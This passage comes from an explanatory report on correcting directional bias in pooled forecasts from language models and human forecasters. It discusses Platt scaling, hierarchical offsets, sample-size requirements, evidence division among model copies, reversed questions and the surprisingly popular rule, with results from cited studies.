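|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 43% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% | 59% |
| 40% | 60% | 45% | 65% |
| 70% | 84% | 60% | 77% |
| **Slope needed** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Intercept needed** | −0.8 | 0 | −1.6 |

An intercept of −0.8 cancels a shift of +0.8 in log odds, whatever the true probability is. In the last column, the slope of 2 doubles the shift, so the intercept has to be −1.6. An analyst therefore has to fit the slope and intercept together.

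To fit a and b to past outcomes, the analyst usually minimizes the log loss, which is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. At the minimum, the corrected forecasts q and the outcomes y satisfy Σ(q − y) = 0, so the directional bias on the questions used for the fit is exactly zero. This holds for any pool, even a useless one, so the correction can only be tested on new questions.

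Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and finds the never-falling curve closest to the outcomes. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it as a form of binning in which the data determine the bins. The six invented questions from the first section had pooled forecasts of 15%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 85%, and only the events at 60% and 85% happened. The curve gives 0% to the three lowest forecasts, 50% to the next two and 100% to the highest.

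Six outcomes are far too few to justify such extreme probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the forecasts, but that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. With thousands of outcomes, the choice may hardly matter. When Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the existing forecasts on their 4,974 questions, isotonic regression scored 0.0756 and Platt scaling 0.0757.

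### One correction for several kinds of question

A single intercept can only remove the average shift in log odds. Suppose a pool's log odds are 0.8 too high on technology questions and 0.8 too low on economics questions. For events with a true probability of 30%, the pool gives 49% in technology and 16% in economics. With equal numbers of each type of question, the best single intercept is close to zero, which leaves both biases in place.

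Biases in the same direction also cause problems if they differ in size. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares trial leaders' forecasts with the actual outcomes. The last two columns below are rough calculations that assume every forecast equals the average.

| Will the trial… | Average forecast | Happened | Intercept needed | Forecast after one intercept of −1.7 |
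|---|---|---|---|---|
| achieve its primary outcome? | 60% | 43% | −0.7 | 21% |
| recruit enough patients? | 79% | 43% | −1.6 | 41% |
| close on time? | 72% | 13% | −2.8 | 32% |

The average of the three intercepts works well for recruitment. On primary outcomes, it turns a 16-point bias towards Yes into a 22-point bias towards No, and on closing dates it leaves forecasts 19 points too high.

One remedy is hierarchical Platt scaling, which Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, applied to ForecastBench's nine question sources. It adds an offset δₛ for each source s:

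ln(q/(1−q)) = a × ln(p/(1−p)) + b + δₛ

The fit minimizes the log loss plus the sum of the squared offsets. The penalty pulls each source's correction toward the shared one, and has more effect when the source has few resolved questions. If the log loss is a sum over questions and q(1 − q) averages 0.15, a source with 20 resolved questions gets roughly 60% of the offset it would get without the penalty, and a source with 200 gets about 94%.

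Murphy's reason for the offsets is that a model may be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of public data series. If this means that its forecasts are too extreme on one source and too moderate on the other, each source would need its own slope, because an offset moves all forecasts from a source in the same direction. Tiwari and colleagues fit a separate slope and intercept for each source, and use the global fit where a source has no earlier outcomes.

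In Murphy's preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling improved forecasts by 0.72 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score, and the hierarchical version improved them by 0.98. At a Brier score of 0.09, one point equals about 0.006. The gains rose to 1.48 and 1.80 points when the model had not seen the crowd's forecast. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear gain. Murphy warns that the evaluation may overstate the gains, because the fit for one forecast could use outcomes of the same question at other dates.

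### People usually need a slope above 1

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research finding that human forecasters tend to overestimate rare events, underestimate very likely ones and avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. Averages of their forecasts can have the same biases.

Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, used a slope and an intercept in log odds to correct forecasts by volunteers on a website. Their hierarchical model, which let the slope and intercept differ between people, improved the average Brier score by 28.2% over simple averaging and did better on 85% of the individual problems. A version without individual differences did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from correcting faults the forecasters shared.

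Guessing which way to correct forecasts can make them worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that intelligence services train analysts to avoid overconfidence and pay almost no attention to underconfidence. Yet the studies it cites found that strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident. More warnings against overconfidence could push analysts' forecasts even closer to 50%. Recalibration avoids this mistake by first measuring the direction and size of the bias.

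### A pool that needed a slope below 1

Li and colleagues found the opposite problem, overconfidence, in their pool of three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. The best Platt fit had a slope of 0.562 and an intercept of −0.508 on their 250 Polymarket questions, and a slope of 0.379 and an intercept of −0.408 on the 231 FutureX questions. Both slopes are far below 1, so extremizing would have moved these forecasts in the wrong direction, as the fixed factor of √3 apparently did for Yuan and colleagues.

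Their own adjustment towards 30%, called asymmetric shrinkage, moves the pooled forecast p in a straight line:

q = 0.30 + w(p − 0.30), with w = 0.5 if p is above 0.30 and w = 0.8 otherwise

The pull is stronger above 30% because forecasts in that range had been much too high on the Polymarket questions, while lower forecasts had been fairly well calibrated. The next table compares the rule with the two Platt fits.

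| Pooled forecast | Platt, fitted on Polymarket | Platt, fitted on FutureX | Asymmetric shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 22% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% | 60% | 60% |

All three corrections have similar effects on forecasts of 50% and 70%. They differ most at 10%, which the FutureX fit more than doubles. Asymmetric shrinkage never gives a forecast above 65%, even when the pooled forecast is 100%, so it would work badly for a set of questions if some were nearly certain to resolve Yes.

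| Correction | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Platt, fitted on the other set | 0.1632 | 0.2069 |
| Platt, fitted on the same set | 0.1591 | 0.2033 |
| Asymmetric shrinkage | 0.1575 | 0.2006 |
| Always forecasting the base rate | 0.1782 | 0.2290 |

The rule improved the Brier score by 9% on FutureX, whose outcomes were not used to design the rule. It also beat the Platt fit that had used the FutureX outcomes, presumably because a straight line with a bend at 30% matched the bias better than Platt scaling's curve did. The margin over the cross-fitted version of the Platt fit was 0.0063, but this comparison has no confidence interval.

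The exact constants mattered little. Moving the anchor to 20% or 40%, or changing either weight, gave FutureX scores between 0.1994 and 0.2058, all better than no correction.

### Does the bias belong to the model?

Li and colleagues conclude that the rule corrects a bias of the model rather than a peculiarity of one question set, because it worked on both sets without adjustment. But only 23.2% of the Polymarket questions and 35.5% of the FutureX questions resolved Yes, so moving high forecasts towards 30% is likely to help on both sets if the forecasts are too extreme, whether or not the model favors Yes.

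The Platt fits support this second reading. When the slope a is below 1, a fit with intercept b leaves only one forecast unchanged, the one with log odds of b/(1 − a). That forecast is 24% for the Polymarket fit and 34% for the FutureX fit, so each fit pulls forecasts almost exactly towards the base rate of its own set. If the pool also had a shift of 0.5 in log odds towards Yes, the unchanged forecast on the Polymarket questions should be around 14%. The negative intercepts are therefore mostly a by-product of low slopes and low base rates. With the same slope and a base rate of 70%, pulling forecasts towards the base rate would take an intercept of about +0.37, which favors Yes.

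Li and colleagues tested other base rates by giving more weight to the questions that had resolved Yes. At a base rate of 70%, their correction still improved the score on the Polymarket questions from 0.3087 to 0.2629. However, they also moved the anchor to the new base rate, which they estimated from 30 outcomes. With an anchor near 70%, the rule raises every forecast below it. The test shows that moving this pool's forecasts towards the correct base rate helps, but the improvement at 70% can't be evidence that the pool leans towards Yes.

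The rule also improved all nine forecasting methods that Li and colleagues used for comparison. Those methods ran on GPT-5.4-mini too and answered the same questions, so their improvement still doesn't show whether the bias came from the model or the questions.

On a different task, newer models had the opposite bias. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol published experimental results and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were generally too low. Compression can't cause that at a base rate of 50%, so these models were biased towards No, and recalibration would need a positive intercept to correct them. They ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time, but their Brier scores were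 not significantly better than the score from always answering 50%.

Igoe and colleagues also trained a smaller model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. In the new area, the model kept much of its calibration but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. This is encouraging for corrections that must carry over to new topics. But all three areas had a base rate of 50%, so the experiment did not test whether calibration would hold if the base rate changed.

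### Recalibrating one model or pooling two

Recalibration and pooling mostly correct different errors, because a fitted curve leaves most of the noise that averaging would reduce. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using forecasts by 70 models on ForecastBench. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether the weaker models in each group could match the most accurate one.

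For each pair of weaker models, they fitted two weights on half the questions and tested the weighted sum on the other half. The best pair matched or beat the benchmark in 11 groups. When they instead applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately, the best recalibrated model matched the benchmark in 7 groups and matched the best pair in only 2.

The comparison favors pairs in two ways. Peng and colleagues picked the winners by their test scores, and an average group had about 70 pairs but only 12 single models, so pairs had more chances to score well by luck. The pairs' weights also don't have to sum to one, so weighting the forecasts is a kind of recalibration. In one group, the best pair was 0.53 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecast plus 0.13 times GPT-4o's, which turns two forecasts of 60% into one of about 40%.

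In nine of the sixteen groups, the best pair's published weights sum to between 0.66 and 0.80, so the pair's forecasts are well below the average of its members' forecasts. In the other seven, the weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06. The five groups in which pooling helped most are all among the nine, so some of the benefit there probably came from lowering forecasts that were too high. Platt scaling can also lower forecasts, but on its own it rarely did as well as pooling.

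Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 are the best pair in one group of questions, where their weights sum to 0.99. Claude Opus 4.1 is also in the best pair in another group, this time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their weights sum to 0.78. Both the partner and the questions differ between the groups, which is a further reason to doubt that a model's bias stays the same across question sets.

Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, not by date, so their results give little evidence of how long fitted weights or a fitted slope remain useful.

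### How many outcomes it takes

Signed errors vary widely because every outcome is either 0 or 1. If a pool has a Brier score of 0.15 and a small bias, its signed errors have a standard deviation of about √0.15, or 0.39. Their average over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.39/√n. For 100 questions that is 0.039, so a bias of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

For a bias β to equal two standard errors, the number of questions has to be:

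n = 4 × 0.15/β²

For β = 0.05, that is 240 questions. With that many, the estimate would still fall short of two standard errors about half the time, so the table also gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

| Bias | Break-even for a correction | Bias equals two standard errors | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 240 | 470 |
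| 0.02 | 375 | 1,500 | 2,900 |

The break-even column comes from a simple correction that subtracts the average past error from each new forecast. This lowers the expected Brier score by β² but adds about 0.15/n because the bias estimate is uncertain. With a true bias of 0.05, the correction starts to improve the expected score after 60 questions. If there is no bias, it worsens the expected score at any sample size, though by less as n grows. Tiwari and colleagues guard against this by leaving forecasts unchanged until at least 150 earlier questions have resolved.

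Related questions carry less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of five about the same event, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 240 to about 530. Murphy's 791 resolved outcomes came from 355 distinct questions, many of which covered the same data series at several dates.

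Estimating a separate offset for each of nine topics, with 240 questions per topic, would take 2,160 questions. The penalty in hierarchical Platt scaling reduces this number by using data from other sources to help estimate each source's correction, but it corrects unusual sources too little.

Collecting that many outcomes for a hybrid pool may take a long time. In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, the Pros and the bots had 63 binary questions in common. At that rate, reaching 240 questions would take about four seasons, and by then the bot makers would probably have switched to newer models.

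### What a fitted correction cannot repair

Any strictly increasing correction, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, keeps the forecasts in the same order and so leaves discrimination unchanged. Asymmetric shrinkage, for example, left the chance that a Yes question ranked above a No question at 75.7% on Li and colleagues' Polymarket set and 71.1% on FutureX.

Offsets for each source are an exception, because they can reorder questions from different sources. With offsets of −0.5 and +0.5, a forecast of 60% from one source falls to 48% while a forecast of 55% from another rises to 67%. If the sources have opposite biases, the reordering improves discrimination. Within a source, the order stays the same, so the pool's mistakes about which events are more likely remain.

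A correction can also become wrong when the model changes. If a new model has no shift but the analyst keeps the old intercept of −0.8, forecasts of 50% become 31% and forecasts of 30% become 16%, so the correction itself causes a bias towards No. A change of questions can be nearly as damaging. In Li and colleagues' tests, a Platt fit from the Polymarket questions achieved 80% of the possible Platt improvement on FutureX, but a fit from FutureX achieved only 27% of the possible improvement on the Polymarket questions.

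A correction fitted to past forecasts on one topic can also make forecasts on another topic worse. In the existential risk tournament of 2022, the panel's forecasts were too high for climate technology and too low for AI progress, so a correction fitted to the climate technology forecasts would have lowered the AI forecasts further.

Recalibrating forecasts of rare events requires very large samples. If a pool gives 2% to events that happen 1% of the time, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 400 such questions, and only about four of the events would happen. An analyst with fewer outcomes has to fit a curve to forecasts between, say, 10% and 90% and assume that the same slope and intercept hold at 2%.

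An event without precedent, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon, has no comparable past outcomes. The analyst can still apply a correction estimated from more ordinary questions, but has no past results to test whether the pooled forecast is biased in the same direction on both.

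## Can the bias be reduced before forecasts are pooled?

Some of the bias can be reduced before forecasts are pooled. Giving forecasters different documents can stop them all making the same mistake about a question, and asking each question in reverse can cancel a shift towards Yes. Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers has worked with people, but so far not with language models. Unlike recalibration, these methods need no past outcomes, so an analyst can use them for events without precedent.

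### Dividing the evidence

In their experiment with three copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Li and colleagues used a system they call InfoDelphi to give each copy partly different documents. For each question, the system ranks up to 20 documents by how closely their words match the question. It gives every copy the top half and divides the rest among them without overlap. Each copy then makes a forecast and cites the documents behind its reasoning. In a second round, each copy reads the others' arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities, and forecasts again. The pooled forecast is the mean of these second forecasts.

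Li and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why this should help. Let ρ be the public share of the documents, and suppose each copy's error is ρ times an error from the public documents plus (1 − ρ) times an error from its private ones. If the private errors are independent of each other and of the public error, the correlation between two copies' errors is:

r = ρ²V₁/(ρ²V₁ + (1 − ρ)²V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the public error, and V₂ is the variance of the private errors. If V₁ and V₂ are equal, the correlation is 1 when every document is public and 0.5 when half are public. Copies of one model probably also make similar mistakes about different documents, which makes the reduction smaller.

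A lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better pool, because each copy also reads less. Li and colleagues describe a version of their model in which every document adds an independent error and each copy averages over what it reads. With 20 documents, half of them public and the rest divided among three copies, each copy reads about 13. The pool's error variance is then 17% lower than if all three copies read the same 13. But if all three read all 20, as in the comparison Li and colleagues ran, the variance under the same formula is another 20% lower. Dividing the documents can therefore be better than giving every copy all 20 only if models weigh evidence less evenly than this, for example because one striking document dominates the forecast of every copy that reads it.

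Something similar happened when three copies forecast whether Trump would meet Putin by 30 November, a question that opened after the two had met in August. Two copies treated coverage of the August meeting as evidence for Yes and gave 97%. The third had private documents that described the meeting as a past event, and it gave 3%. After the copies exchanged arguments, all three gave less than 10%, and the question resolved No.

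The table shows the Brier scores of several versions on the 250 Polymarket questions, before InfoDelphi's final calibration step.

| Documents | What the copies exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Partly different | Arguments | 0.1647 |
| Partly different, dealt at random | Arguments | 0.1665 |
| Partly different | Probabilities | 0.1687 |
| Partly different | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| The same | Arguments | 0.1649 |
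| The same | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 |

On these questions, hiding the probabilities was enough to match the full system without dividing the documents. When the copies exchanged only probabilities, dividing the documents was nearly enough. Only the version in the last row was significantly worse than the full system. On FutureX, most of the gain came from dividing the documents. In a hybrid pool, hiding the market price from the models is a similar precaution.

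Dividing the evidence can reduce only one of the three faults, common question-level error, and only when some of the documents support the correct answer. One question asked whether Starbucks would use the phrase "Comparable Sales" on an earnings call. The documents all contained "Comparable Store Sales", which didn't count. All three copies gave at least 93% in both rounds, and the question resolved No. On another question, none of the documents mentioned that a football player might be traded. The copies all gave 12% to 14%, and he was traded.

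Dividing the documents among the copies doesn't correct a shift or compression, because the shared bias is a separate term in the formula for the pool's error and the division leaves it unchanged. InfoDelphi's prompt told the copies to start from a base rate and warned that questions about whether something will happen by a given date resolve "No" more often than the coverage suggests. The copies' high forecasts were still much too high. Li and colleagues did not test the system without the warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat.

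### Asking the question both ways

Suppose a model gives 62% to "Will the two governments sign a ceasefire?" and 50% to "Will the two governments fail to sign a ceasefire?" The second answer implies a 50% chance of signing, so the average is 56%. A shift towards Yes raises the first estimate of signing and lowers the second, so averaging largely cancels it. The next table shows this for a model whose log odds are always 0.8 too high.

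| True probability | Asked directly | Implied by the reversed question | Mean | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 23% | 41% | 40% |
| 70% | 84% | 51% | 68% | 70% |

Averaging the log odds removes the shift exactly, so the analyst doesn't need to know its size in advance. Results on OptimismBench's pairs of good and bad outcomes suggest that some current models have this kind of bias.

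Asking a model a question and its reverse, then averaging the two implied probabilities of the event, cannot correct compression, because a compressed forecast and its reverse already add up to 100%. It cannot correct a mistaken belief either. A model that has read a false report that the ceasefire text is ready may give 80% to signing and 20% to not signing, and the average probability of signing is still 80%. Averaging also fails to correct a tendency to overestimate change if the model recognizes that "Will the prime minister stay?" and "Will the prime minister leave?" describe the same event.

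Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many shared mistakes a reversed question can expose. They tested 15 open-weight models on factual claims and their opposites, such as whether 61 is smaller or larger than 72. When two models both accepted a false claim, they also both accepted the true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer Yes. In the other cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent but wrong. The study did not test forecasts, but a mistaken forecast can be consistent in the same way.

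Reversing the question can also cost accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 their ForecastBench questions in reverse, its Brier score was 0.1765, compared with 0.1517 for the original wording, although the events were the same. By Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, averaging the two forecasts would score roughly the mean of the two scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts:

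(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 ≈ 0.152

That is no better than asking the original question alone. Asking the original question twice and averaging would have scored about 0.146, judging by how much ten runs improved on one. GPT-5.1's average lean was at most about 5 points, so the reversal had little to correct. The method should help more with a model that has a larger lean.

### Making related forecasts consistent

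Yuan and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, which compares a question with several related ones. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the reverse, a chain of broader and narrower versions and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The resulting groups averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts in a group and their reasoning, and produced new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy on earlier questions and penalized inconsistency and large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

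Consistency alone doesn't show which forecast to change. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. The smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent moves both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong.

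The next table compares the full method with simpler ones. The last column is the change in the mean squared mismatch between each question and its reverse.

| Method | Brier score | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −89% |
| Training without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −72% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −85% |
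| Plain mean of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −76% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |

The full method improved the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, but little of the gain came from consistency. The score improved just as much without the penalty for inconsistency, and almost as much when the smaller model read ten runs of the same question. Most of the gain disappeared when the model could not read the reasoning. That version had learned from the same past outcomes, so ordinary recalibration probably doesn't explain much of the gain either.

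A more likely explanation is that one run includes evidence or a condition that another misses, and a model that reads several runs can pick out the better argument. The method could then correct some question-level errors that a plain average would keep, but not an error that appears in every run. Its advantage over the plain mean of ten runs is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and Yuan and colleagues do not report signed errors, so the effect on directional bias is unknown.

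### Asking what others will say

A crowd can be wrong even when some of its members know the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) suggests asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The proposed rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people vote yes and expect 95% to agree, while the 20% who know the answer expect 80% to vote yes. The average predicted share for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. No actually gets 20%, so it is surprisingly popular.

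Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The questions about art prices are the closest to forecasting. People know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each person allows for this separately, so a vote counts the same base rate many times. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional was right about 30% of the time, but a majority vote of professionals was right only about 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes was in effect enough to select a high price.

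Palley and Soll (2019) adapted the idea to numerical estimates in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. Each forecaster gives an estimate and a guess of the others' average estimate. The simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, is:

new forecast = 2 × average forecast − average guess

Suppose every forecaster has read a briefing that suggests 80%, and each also has private evidence, which suggests 50% on average. If they give the two equal weight, their average forecast is 65%. To guess the others' average forecast, each forecaster gives equal weight to the briefing, which the others have also read, and to their own forecast, which is their best guide to the others' private evidence. The average guess is halfway between 80% and 65%, or 72.5%, so the pivoted forecast is 2 × 65% − 72.5% = 57.5%. This raises the weight on the private evidence from 50% to 75%.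 The extra weight makes sense in a large crowd, because averaging cancels most of the errors in the private evidence but leaves any error in the briefing.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, two of them in real-world settings, in which the minimal pivot could significantly outperform the crowd average. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction for one-off questions where the forecasters have no track record.

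Pivoting can reduce the error that forecasters have in common on a question because they saw the same evidence, provided they know which evidence is shared. If they expect everyone else to agree with them, their average guess of others' forecasts equals the average forecast, and pivoting changes nothing. If the shared evidence is right and the private evidence is misleading, pivoting moves the forecast the wrong way. In a small crowd, it also magnifies the noise in the private evidence.

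If every forecast and every guess is 10 points too high, the pivoted forecast is also 10 points too high, as with any pool whose weights sum to one. The weight of −1 on the average guess can also produce probabilities below 0% or above 100%, as other negative weights can. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that pivoting tended to work best when the coin's true chance was near 50% and less well near 0% or 100%. That is a drawback for geopolitical questions, many of which concern unlikely events.

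### Tests on language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on five open-weight models, using 25 answers from each model to every question. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training, the rule did no better than chance. Neither did majority voting or weighting by confidence, so there may have been no informed minority for the rule to identify. Models that can search for news might do better.

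Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that, on 35 very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models usually got these questions wrong, so reversing the majority vote would also have worked. They also found that the models were much better at predicting what other models would answer than at judging whether an answer was correct. The surprisingly popular rule needs a minority of respondents who know the answer and expect to be outvoted, which these models rarely provided.

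Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give a different reason to expect little from the rule. They prove that, in their model of a panel of LLMs, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the rule than under majority voting. Their version of the rule estimates the predictions from correlations between the models' answers over many questions, instead of asking the models for them. They argue that LLMs have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in human crowds, so the rule has less to correct. That may be true of questions most models get right, but it doesn't help on questions where they share a mistake.

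Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested the surprisingly popular rule and several related ones on 871 code-review questions with four models. All the rules were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, but they reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes both results to the rules making the panel less confident, which suggests they corrected overconfidence rather than a shared mistake. By contrast, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, found that even a little information about people's predictions of others' answers helped a human crowd beat conventional voting.
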